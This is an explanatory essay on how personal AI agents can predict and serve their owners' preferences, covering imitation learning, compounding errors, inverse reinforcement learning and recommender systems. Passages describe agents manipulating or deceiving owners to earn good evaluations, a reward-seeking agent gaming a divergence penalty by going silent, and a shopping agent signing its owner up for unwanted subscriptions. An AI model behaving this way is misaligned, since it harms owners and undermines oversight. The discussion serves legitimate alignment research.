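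The other benchmark is how well people predict the choices of someone close to them. When patients are too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates, usually family members, separately answered questions about hypothetical treatment choices. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

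That 68% isn't comparable with the interview twins' 69%. Many treatment questions offered only a choice between accepting and refusing, so random guessing would get about half of those right, while the General Social Survey questions had nearly four options on average. The surrogates were also predicting rare and frightening decisions that most patients had never faced. Their record does show that knowing someone for a long time doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Whether any prediction, human or automated, can stand in for a patient's consent is a separate question. Doctors turn to surrogates because the patient can't answer, whereas an agent can usually message its owner and wait for a reply.

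## What copying predicted decisions guarantees, and how errors grow

An imitation policy chooses each action with the predicted probability that the owner would choose it. Given the preference model's estimates for the flood insurance panel, the hydrologist's agent would accept with probability 57%, ask for another time with probability 26%, and decline with probability 17%.

If the estimates are right, always sending the likeliest reply would match her decision on a single invitation 57% of the time, against 42% for the random draw. But across 100 similar invitations, it would accept every one, while she would have declined about 17. The random draw keeps the overall pattern of her behaviour, which is what the formal guarantees for imitation mostly cover.

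### The safety argument

An agent that pursues a goal may take any route that works, including ones its designers never considered. An imitation policy contains no goal, and Yudkowsky (2016) defines an imitation-based agent as one whose output matches what a reference human would do as closely as possible. He suggests that this may eliminate goal-driven bad behaviour that the human would clearly not engage in.

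The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such an agent a copycat in *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. The copycat's main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the hydrologist would never empty her savings account to buy a painting, an agent that copied her perfectly wouldn't either, and nobody would have to anticipate that case.

In another Arbital post, Christiano groups imitation with two similar designs and calls them all act-based agents. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, an approval-directed agent takes the one the user would most approve of, and a narrow value learner takes the one the user would prefer. All three act on what the user wants done next rather than aiming at a distant outcome. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly the user would rate each option if she considered it at length.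 The hydrologist might accept the panel if she answered between meetings, but after ten minutes' thought she might rate asking for a daytime slot higher. An imitation learner would then probably accept, and an approval-directed agent would ask for the daytime slot.

Christiano argues that act-based agents can tolerate many errors in their model of the user. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user would not choose or approve of her own death. Many slightly wrong models would also lead an agent to ask the user what to do and not to manipulate her, so she could correct the remaining errors.

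Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might learn that people maximize expected utility, get their utility function slightly wrong, and kill the user because that action scored highest. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, and that the real question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice the mistake.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post, accepted the robustness argument for actions drawn from the range of things people do, but not for an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action. If a model of the owner scores a thousand possible replies with some random error, the top-scoring reply will often be one whose score is too high. An approval-directed agent picks that reply, while an imitation policy rarely does.

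In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes revisits approval-directed agents and explains their appeal by comparing them with an agent that tries to earn a good evaluation from a person later. That agent can succeed by deceiving or manipulating her. An approval-directed agent chooses a plan based on how she would judge it now, and she would presumably reject a plan to deceive her.

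Byrnes sees two obstacles. An agent considers far too many plans for a person to judge, so a learned model has to stand in for the person, and its judgements may differ from theirs. The model also can't usefully judge a plan that the person wouldn't understand. He thinks human pride works in a similar way, since people avoid acts that someone they admire would despise, but he doesn't know whether this leads to a solution.

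### Why a near copy can be worthless

Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that machines and people have different abilities. He imagines a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

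The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a robot that always does so has no overlap with her behaviour, while a robot that always fails has a 5% overlap. A rule that rewards similarity therefore favours the robot that always fails, even though the person would rather have the blocks stacked slowly than not at all.

The same thing could happen with email. Suppose the hydrologist almost always declines invitations by phoning the organiser, and ignores about one in twenty. If her agent can't make phone calls, the only part of her behaviour it can reproduce exactly is ignoring people. A polite refusal by email would serve her far better, but she has never sent one. The agent can choose to send one only if it has some idea of what her phone calls were for and can judge how well different replies serve that purpose. Christiano similarly thinks the sensible response is to maximize something,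 such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, even though maximization brings back some of the problems that imitation was supposed to avoid.

He also proposed a partial fix in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person and an AI system both perform a task, and a second AI system guesses which of them produced each result. The first AI tries to pass as the person, and the person always completes the task, but in a way that could pass for the AI's work. For example, the hydrologist could start declining by email in short, plain sentences that her agent can learn.

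The method works only for tasks that the owner and the agent can both do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and it may be much smaller than what either can do alone. If one can only walk and the other can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. The owner also has to change how she works to suit the agent.

An agent that perfectly copies its owner's decisions decides no better than she does. Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. The early tester whose dot noticed an unbilled publication had forgotten to send the invoice, and an exact copy of him would have forgotten too. Christiano suggests letting the person use AI tools while producing the examples, so that the agent learns from someone more capable. The record would then show what the owner does with help, which may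 be what she wants from an agent, but not what she would do alone.

### How one mistake leads to others

Developers usually build an imitator by behaviour cloning. They train a model to predict the owner's actions from her record, then let the model act. Fine-tuning on her emails and choices is one form of this.

Suppose an agent has to arrange the hydrologist's trip to a conference, which takes 20 decisions about flights, hotels, meetings and messages. Early on, it books a flight for Sunday evening, though she always travels on Monday morning. It then has to book an extra hotel night and explain her absence from a family lunch. Her record contains no examples of either, because she never made the mistake that led to them. The agent is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which may lead to situations even less like those in her record.

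*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives limits on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions and ε the agent's error rate in the situations that the owner's behaviour leads to. If the loss from each decision is at most 1, the expected total loss under behaviour cloning exceeds the owner's by at most T²ε. With 20 decisions, a 1% error rate and a loss of 1 per mistake, the limit is 20² × 0.01 = 4 expected mistakes.

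That is twenty times the 0.2 mistakes expected if no mistake affected any later decision. Suppose all the agent's errors fall on the first decision, which it gets wrong 20% of the time. Averaged over 20 decisions, that is an error rate of 1%. If a wrong first decision puts the agent in situations so unfamiliar that it gets every later decision wrong too, it makes 20 mistakes 20% of the time, or 4 on average. If the errors are instead spread evenly and the first one makes every later decision wrong, the average is about 2.

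Corrective feedback can reduce this growth. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), which starts with a model trained on the expert's record. The model then acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds those answers to the record and trains the model again. After several rounds, the record includes situations that the model's mistakes create, such as arriving on a Sunday.

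If the agent makes T decisions with an error rate of ε in the situations it actually encounters, its extra loss is at most uTε. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the loss is the number of decisions that differ from the expert's, u is 1, so the limit for 20 decisions at a 1% error rate is 1 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

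Feedback helps much less when mistakes are hard to undo. If one wrong action can ruin all 20 steps whatever the owner does next, u is 20 and the limit is 4 again. She can cancel a hotel room in a minute, but she may not be able to undo a resignation letter the agent has sent. The two limits also apply the 1% error rate to different situations. The limit for cloning applies it to situations the owner would have reached herself, while the lower limit requires 1% in the situations the agent gets itself into, which will usually be harder to achieve.

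*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a simpler calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. It can reach a success rate of s on tasks of up to ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 69-step task half the time, and at 99.9% it completes a task of about 690 steps half the time. At the 69% agreement that interview-based twins reached on survey questions, it would fail more than half the time on two decisions in a row. Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts, because language models' accuracy changes during a task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

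### Whether cloning has to be this bad

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of a cloned policy need not always grow with the square of the number of steps. The older analysis assumed a training loss that counts wrong predictions, while they studied training on the log-probability of the expert's actions, as in fine-tuning. The log-probabilities of the steps in a run add up to the log-probability of the whole run, so this training limits how far the agent's complete runs can differ from the expert's.

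If the expert follows one rule throughout and that rule always gives the same action in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Without further assumptions, corrective feedback can't improve on this. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, measured on a scale that didn't depend on task length, stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

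The result depends on two conditions that a personal agent is unlikely to meet. The set of policies the model can represent must include the expert's exact policy, but an owner model is unlikely to describe a person exactly. The expert must also be consistent, but people repeat only about 80% of their own survey answers. Foster and colleagues proved that when an expert's choices vary, it can be impossible to keep errors from growing with the square of the number of steps, although a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes can slow this growth.

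The problem also occurs in practice with language models. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues trained small models to fix software bugs by imitating stronger expert models. As a task went on, the small models reached situations that differed more and more from the expert's. In one case, a small model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over and fixed it.

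The researchers trained the small model on such handovers. It began a task, the expert took over at a random point, and the small model learned only from the expert's part of the successful runs. Compared with ordinary imitation, this raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, by a relative 14% for the smaller of two models and 13% for the larger.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a version closer to the original. The learner and the teacher took turns at random, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. At every turn, the teacher also supplied the action it preferred. The two trained models fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the bugs on the same test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best other training method. Both models are small and far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, but the comparison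 between methods is still useful.

Personal agents can't easily copy this approach. The teacher in these experiments was another model that could answer at every turn of thousands of tasks. If a hydrologist had to tell her agent what she would have done at each of 20 steps in planning a trip, the agent would save her little work. Software tests can also show whether a bug is fixed, but checking whether an email says what she would have said requires asking her.

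### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

DAgger also assumes that the agent can practise the same task many times, starting afresh each time. A personal agent can't restart its dealings with a client or a friend after a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns while it works, in an environment that never resets.

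The agent starts with many possible models of the person, called the demonstrator, and weights each by how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action herself, models that gave that action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The agent's own actions don't change the weights, so it never treats its guesses as evidence of what she wants.

Before each decision, the agent ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. It performs each action with that probability, and asks the demonstrator with the probability left over.

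Suppose the hydrologist's agent has four models with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. It drops the last model, because 0.01 is less than 5% of the total weight. The others make these predictions about the panel:

| Model | Weight | Accept | Ask for another time | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says yes to people she knows | 0.60 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| She says yes to topics in her field | 0.30 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
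| She is protecting her evenings | 0.09 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Lowest of the three | | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The agent accepts with probability 20%, asks for another time with probability 20%, declines with probability 10%, and asks her the remaining 50% of the time. An agent that followed a weighted average of the three models would have accepted 62% of the time and never asked her. If her later choices show that she isn't protecting her evenings and the third model drops out, the lowest probability of accepting rises to 60%, the other two stay the same, and the agent asks her only 10% of the time.

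Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays among this agent's leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12). Because this bound is finite, the agent can't keep asking at a steady rate forever.

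The most important result for safety is an upper limit on how likely an event is when the imitator is in charge, if that event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator making every decision. The limit holds as long as the true model remains among the leading ones, and it covers events of any kind, including ones nobody thought to forbid. However, it falls slowly, roughly with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator, so the limit for an event a thousand times rarer may be only a little lower.

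The limit on questions is also very loose. With three possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 7 trillion, so the theorem alone would allow the agent to ask about every decision in a human lifetime. The agent asked far fewer questions in a small simulation, where it learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It began with about half a million models and went through 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. It asked about 487 times on average, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

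The guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to meet outside a simulation. The collection has to include the true model of the demonstrator, and someone has to set α well below that model's starting weight without knowing the weight. The safety result also assumes that the world responds the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator acts, and that the demonstrator's habits don't depend on which of them acted before. The colleague might answer differently if she knew an agent had written the email, and the hydrologist might become less careful once the agent handles most of her invitations.

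### Why a penalty for straying can fail

Many designers want an agent that achieves more than its owner would but still behaves much as she would. A common method is to train the agent to earn a reward and penalize it for departing from a trusted policy. Developers train chatbots this way, using a model that predicts human text as the trusted policy.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/β(a)), where the sum runs over the possible actions, π is the agent's policy and β is the predicted human policy. It measures, in units called nats, how surprising the agent's behaviour would be to someone who expected β. If the agent always takes an action that has a 1% chance under β, the penalty is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. If the action has no chance under β, the penalty is infinite.

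Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this can fail when β is only a prediction of a person. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it gives them some probability. Sampling from the predictor would rarely produce these actions, but an agent seeking reward can find one and choose it every time for a modest penalty. In the example above, if the owner would never take the action, the agent's divergence from the prediction is still 4.6 nats, but its divergence from her actual behavior is infinite.

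Over a long run, the penalty per action can become tiny. After the agent has done something strange a few times, the predictor assigns a higher probability to it happening again, so each repetition adds almost no penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. After any unprecedented event, some policy always earns nearly the maximum reward at a limited penalty. That limit depends mainly on how short a description of the goal and the new event can be. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly.

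They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student and received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It could stray from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing as well, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the penalty came at the start, and staying silent afterwards added little to it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less consistently.

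An agent with a 10-nat budget can always follow a pattern that the predictor expects in only one of about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably behaved less like real people than its penalty suggested. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment doesn't show an agent discovering a dangerous strategy, and the researchers say current systems were too weak to show the full failure described in their theory.

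A shopping agent could have the same problem. Suppose its maker rewards it for completed purchases and penalizes it for departing from what the owner would probably buy. The owner's record has no information about subscriptions to a kind of product that appeared last week, so the owner model gives some probability to her wanting one. The agent can sign her up for every such offer, and after the first few, the model will predict that she normally subscribes.

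As a repair, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would stay close to the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns it. If the true model is among the leading models, this probability can't be higher than the person's real probability of taking the action. If a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator is within a given limit, its divergence from the real person is therefore within the same limit. An action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, so taking it carries an infinite penalty.

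Sometimes no action will fit the budget, and the agent will have to ask. Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they don't recommend relying on this where catastrophe is possible. The limit would also hold the agent back when a strange action is better than anything the owner would have done.

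A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper suggested that strange behaviour with a low penalty might look strange in a high-level summary, even if each step looks ordinary. Nobody in that exchange had tested the idea. A personal agent could try it fairly easily by summarising its actions for its owner, who would notice "subscribed to eleven services this week" more readily than eleven separate confirmations.

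### Decisions the owner could never have faced

All these methods assume there is a fact about what the owner would do. That is doubtful for many of an agent's decisions, because the owner has never been able to act as quickly, reach as many people or read as much as the agent can.

Christiano explains being "in the AI's situation" by imagining the owner operating the AI by remote control, so that she chooses between the same actions as the agent. But this doesn't settle whether the imagined owner has read all 600 messages that the agent has read, or whether she has the patience to deal with the matter at three in the morning.

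In the utility scores for the panel, asking the host for a daytime slot lost 1.8 points for the trouble of asking, which made accepting the most likely reply, at 57%. An agent can write that email in a second. If all 1.8 points came from the effort, and the imagined owner is spared it, asking scores 2.2, and the model predicts a 68% chance that she asks for another time and only a 25% chance that she accepts. If the points came from her dislike of imposing on a host, the agent's speed doesn't change the original prediction. Her record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because asking has always involved both the effort and the imposition for her.

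An agent's wider reach raises the same difficulty. Perhaps the hydrologist has never asked more than five colleagues at once to comment on a chapter. Her agent could ask 200, each with a personal note. She may have stopped at five because writing the notes took all afternoon, or because she thinks it rude to ask 200 busy people for a favour. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of imitation as a safety strategy, one participant worries more generally that people may not behave safely in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case accurate copies of them wouldn't either.

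People also learn from experience. If the hydrologist could write to 200 colleagues, she might try it once, get some irritated replies, and never do it again. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual learn* (2026) that training a model to imitate a person doesn't give it the person's ability to keep learning. A developer can train the agent further, but that training may not change it in the way the experience would have changed her.

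The agent can ask its owner whether to send the 200 emails. Her answer will settle what to do, but it may not reveal a preference she already had. She may be thinking about the question for the first time, and she might answer differently if the agent described the same plan as "getting wider feedback" or as "a mass mailing".

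## Whether to follow habits, stated wishes or interests

An owner's record may contain no answer to a decision she has never faced, and even for one she has faced many times, it may contain several conflicting answers.

Suppose the hydrologist tells her agent to find the cheapest flight to a conference in Chicago. One ticket costs $95, but the flight leaves at 5:40 in the morning and has a stop. A direct mid-morning flight costs $180, and a flexible ticket with extra legroom on the same plane costs $420. She bought flexible tickets for eight of her last ten trips. If she compared all three, she would remember that she has never changed a flexible ticket and that she is giving a talk the day she lands, and she would choose the $180 flight.

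Her revealed preference, inferred from what she does, is for the $420 ticket. Her stated preference is for the $95 one. Her reflective preference, which she would endorse after thinking it over, is for the $180 one.

A traveller's past bookings, stated wishes and reflective preferences can each mislead her agent. Her university may have paid for her flexible tickets, in which case they show what its budget allowed. When she asked for the "cheapest" flight, she may have meant "don't spend much", without thinking about getting up at three to catch it. The agent can't observe what she would prefer on reflection until she has reflected, so acting on that preference means acting on another prediction.

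### Working back from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given one to find behaviour that earns a high total score. The logit model of the hydrologist's invitations is a one-step example of the inverse method. In longer tasks, the method also has to account for the situations each action leads to.

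A goal can carry over to situations the owner has never met. An agent that knew the hydrologist wanted to arrive rested could book her a sleeper train, which an agent that only copied her habits would never do. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a designer who wants to serve someone's preferences needs the true reward function, while one who only wants to imitate her can use any inferred function that helps with imitation.

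Unfortunately, a reward function can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example, which scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the flood insurance panel, the scores are ln 0.57 = −0.56 for accepting, −1.35 for asking for another time and −1.77 for declining. Putting these into the logit formula returns exactly the original probabilities. But the score for action a in situation s is really

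r(s, a) + δ·E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where r is the true reward, V is the value of being in a situation, s′ is the situation that follows, and δ is the weight on the future. The score therefore mixes what she gets from the panel with what she expects it to lead to. If she accepts panels mainly because they bring in consulting work, an agent using these scores will expect her to keep accepting them after she gives up consulting. An experimenter could change her circumstances to see which explanation holds, but few owners would put up with that.

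An assistance game makes learning the owner's goals part of the agent's task. In the original version, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns.

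*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the idea to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told what the structure is. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to language-model agents, with the user's possible goals written as sentences.

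These systems all need a model of how a person with a given goal behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the human's whole way of choosing. An agent can learn from the purchase of a $420 ticket only if it already assumes how often someone who wanted to save money would buy one anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* tests its assistant on a simulated user that differs from the assistant's model of the user, because a real assistant would never have an exact model. This makes the test fairer, but a developer still has to choose the assistant's model.

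### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the necessary assumption can't come from behaviour alone. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases, forgetfulness and errors. Her policy π is what she does in every possible situation, and a pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π.

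For any reward function, some planner would combine with it to produce π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. The hydrologist may want comfort and buy her tickets sensibly. She may want to save money but fail to notice that the booking site preselects the flexible ticket. She may even want the most uncomfortable journey available and be very bad at arranging it. More observation can't rule out any of these explanations, because the proof assumes that the agent already knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

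The potential harm is large. It can be measured as regret, the value lost by following one plan instead of the best one. If the agent assumes nothing about how its owner turns goals into actions, then whatever the agent does, some reward function fits the owner's behaviour and makes the agent's regret at least half of the greatest possible.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program that reproduces the hydrologist's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce some absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and simply acts as she does, or that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds.

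A sensible explanation has to describe the owner's actual biases. In one experiment the researchers cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a planner would have to include many such effects and their sizes.

The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture and may be wrong. If people pursue goals imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both the goals and the imperfections. Even then, reversing every score in the reward function and having the planner pursue the opposite of its reward would produce the same behaviour with a program that is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an owner who wants to save money from one who wants to waste it.

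Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and call because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests to her that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

An agent that only predicts decisions can partly avoid the problem. It can use the hydrologist's policy to predict that she will buy another flexible ticket, without knowing her reasons. It needs her reasons to correct her mistakes or to predict a decision unlike any in her record.

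### Adding assumptions, or asking

People often agree when they guess someone else's goals, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include judgements about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The most common assumption in this field, and the one behind the logit formula, is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this assumption reliably identifies the best action only if people take that action more often than any other. If the hydrologist should have been buying standard tickets all along, her eight flexible tickets violate this condition, and each new flexible ticket will make the agent more confident in the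 wrong conclusion that flexible tickets are best for her.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a person can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how preferences really relate to behaviour.

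Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. With enough data, this gives the best possible inference even when people pursue their goals badly or only hint at them, and it worked well in simulated robot tasks. However, the people whose goals the model infers must behave in the same way as the people in the training data. A developer could collect examples by asking volunteers to book flights with assigned goals, such as spending as little as possible, but the hydrologist may make different mistakes when pursuing her own goals.

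The agent could instead ask its owner what she wants. Her answers rule out many explanations of her behavior, provided the agent assumes that she usually means what she says. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on details as trivial as the order of the questions. People also overlook their own biases, and some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Her answers are therefore further evidence about her preferences, and the agent has to interpret them too.

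"Find the cheapest" is also an instruction, and it would still be one if she were wrong about her own preferences. None of the theorems covers this, because they treat everything a person does as evidence of what she wants.

### What recommenders learn from clicks

Recommender systems have long relied on revealed preference, mostly treating a click or a long look as a sign that the user wanted the item. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these systems to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. In their model, the platform is designed only to make its users happy, but it can fail because it judges their happiness by their behaviour.

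The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until she has had enough, which happens after each post with probability 1 − q. Reading a post also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. She therefore reads an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that she values and then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. Her average net benefit from a visit is

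(v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Without an impulsive self, she reads 5 posts and gains 2.5. If the platform makes its posts harder to resist, so that p rises to 0.5, she reads 6 posts but gains only 1.5. At p = 0.7, she reads 7.3 posts and gains 0.2. At p = 0.8, a visit would last 9 posts and leave her 1.5 worse off, so her reflective self, which decides whether to visit at all, quits. Until then, the platform records steadily rising engagement.

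But if p had stayed at 0 and she had read 7.3 posts because they held her interest for longer, she would have gained 3.7. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of these is happening. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with small amounts of other information. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos might not agree that only her reflective self's preferences count.

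*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected in February 2023 the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

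Users rated tweets from the engagement-based feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those from the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-based feed's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed. Users' habits therefore gave the ranking some information about what they wanted, but it got their preferences wrong on politics, where people may read things they would rather not see.

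The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about the same. The pool contained only about 20 tweets per user, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. The study looked at only one point in time, so it couldn't show whether the ranking changed what users wanted over time.

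In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested whether programs learn more prejudice from quick choices than from slow ones. They asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, and randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a countdown clock, while others had fifteen minutes. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group. The difference was 3.1 percentage points for those with five minutes and 1.4 points for those with fifteen.

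The researchers then trained one ranking program on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. The first ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about 1 place higher. In a repeat with 753 white men, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places. But the men's own choices showed no significant group preference, with or without time pressure, so the repeat supports the explanation less well than the first experiment does.

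Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. Among American users, the News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for how much users wanted to see each post. They found no such bias in the friend suggestions. The same pattern appeared between Hindus and Muslims in India. The two features differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that quick reactions caused the bias. And in the Twitter study, favouring people's considered answers removed political opponents' posts, so people aren't always more open-minded when they take longer to judge.

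A personal agent could give more weight to careful choices. It can learn more about the hydrologist's preferences from a desk chair she spent two weeks choosing than from coffee she reordered with one tap at midnight. Her browser history and purchase times would often show which choices were careful.

### Agents that recommend dearer options to wealthier owners

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials to find out what shopping agents do with personal information. They gave 13 models access to the profile or inbox of an invented user and asked for five recommendations from a fixed list of 200 options, which were either flights from Denver to Chicago, monthly health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. The 32 user profiles, all named Alex, covered every combination of five traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events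 and neighbourhood. Each trait had two levels, such as wealthy or struggling financially.

The researchers compared the average price of the five recommendations for wealthy and poor users who made identical requests. Eight models recommended dearer options to wealthier users in every category that had enough valid trials. The table gives the differences for nine of the thirteen models, averaged over several kinds of request:

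| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year | Flights, financial data blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid trials | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 | $1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 | −$2 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 | −$11 |
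| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 | −$1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 | $6 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 | −$2 |

More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, and within the GPT-5 family the flight gap grew with model size. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but made little use of them when recommending flights. All thirteen models are less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

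Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Access to personal data raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users, compared with recommendations from an agent that knew nothing about the user. For insurance, the average rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for poor users.

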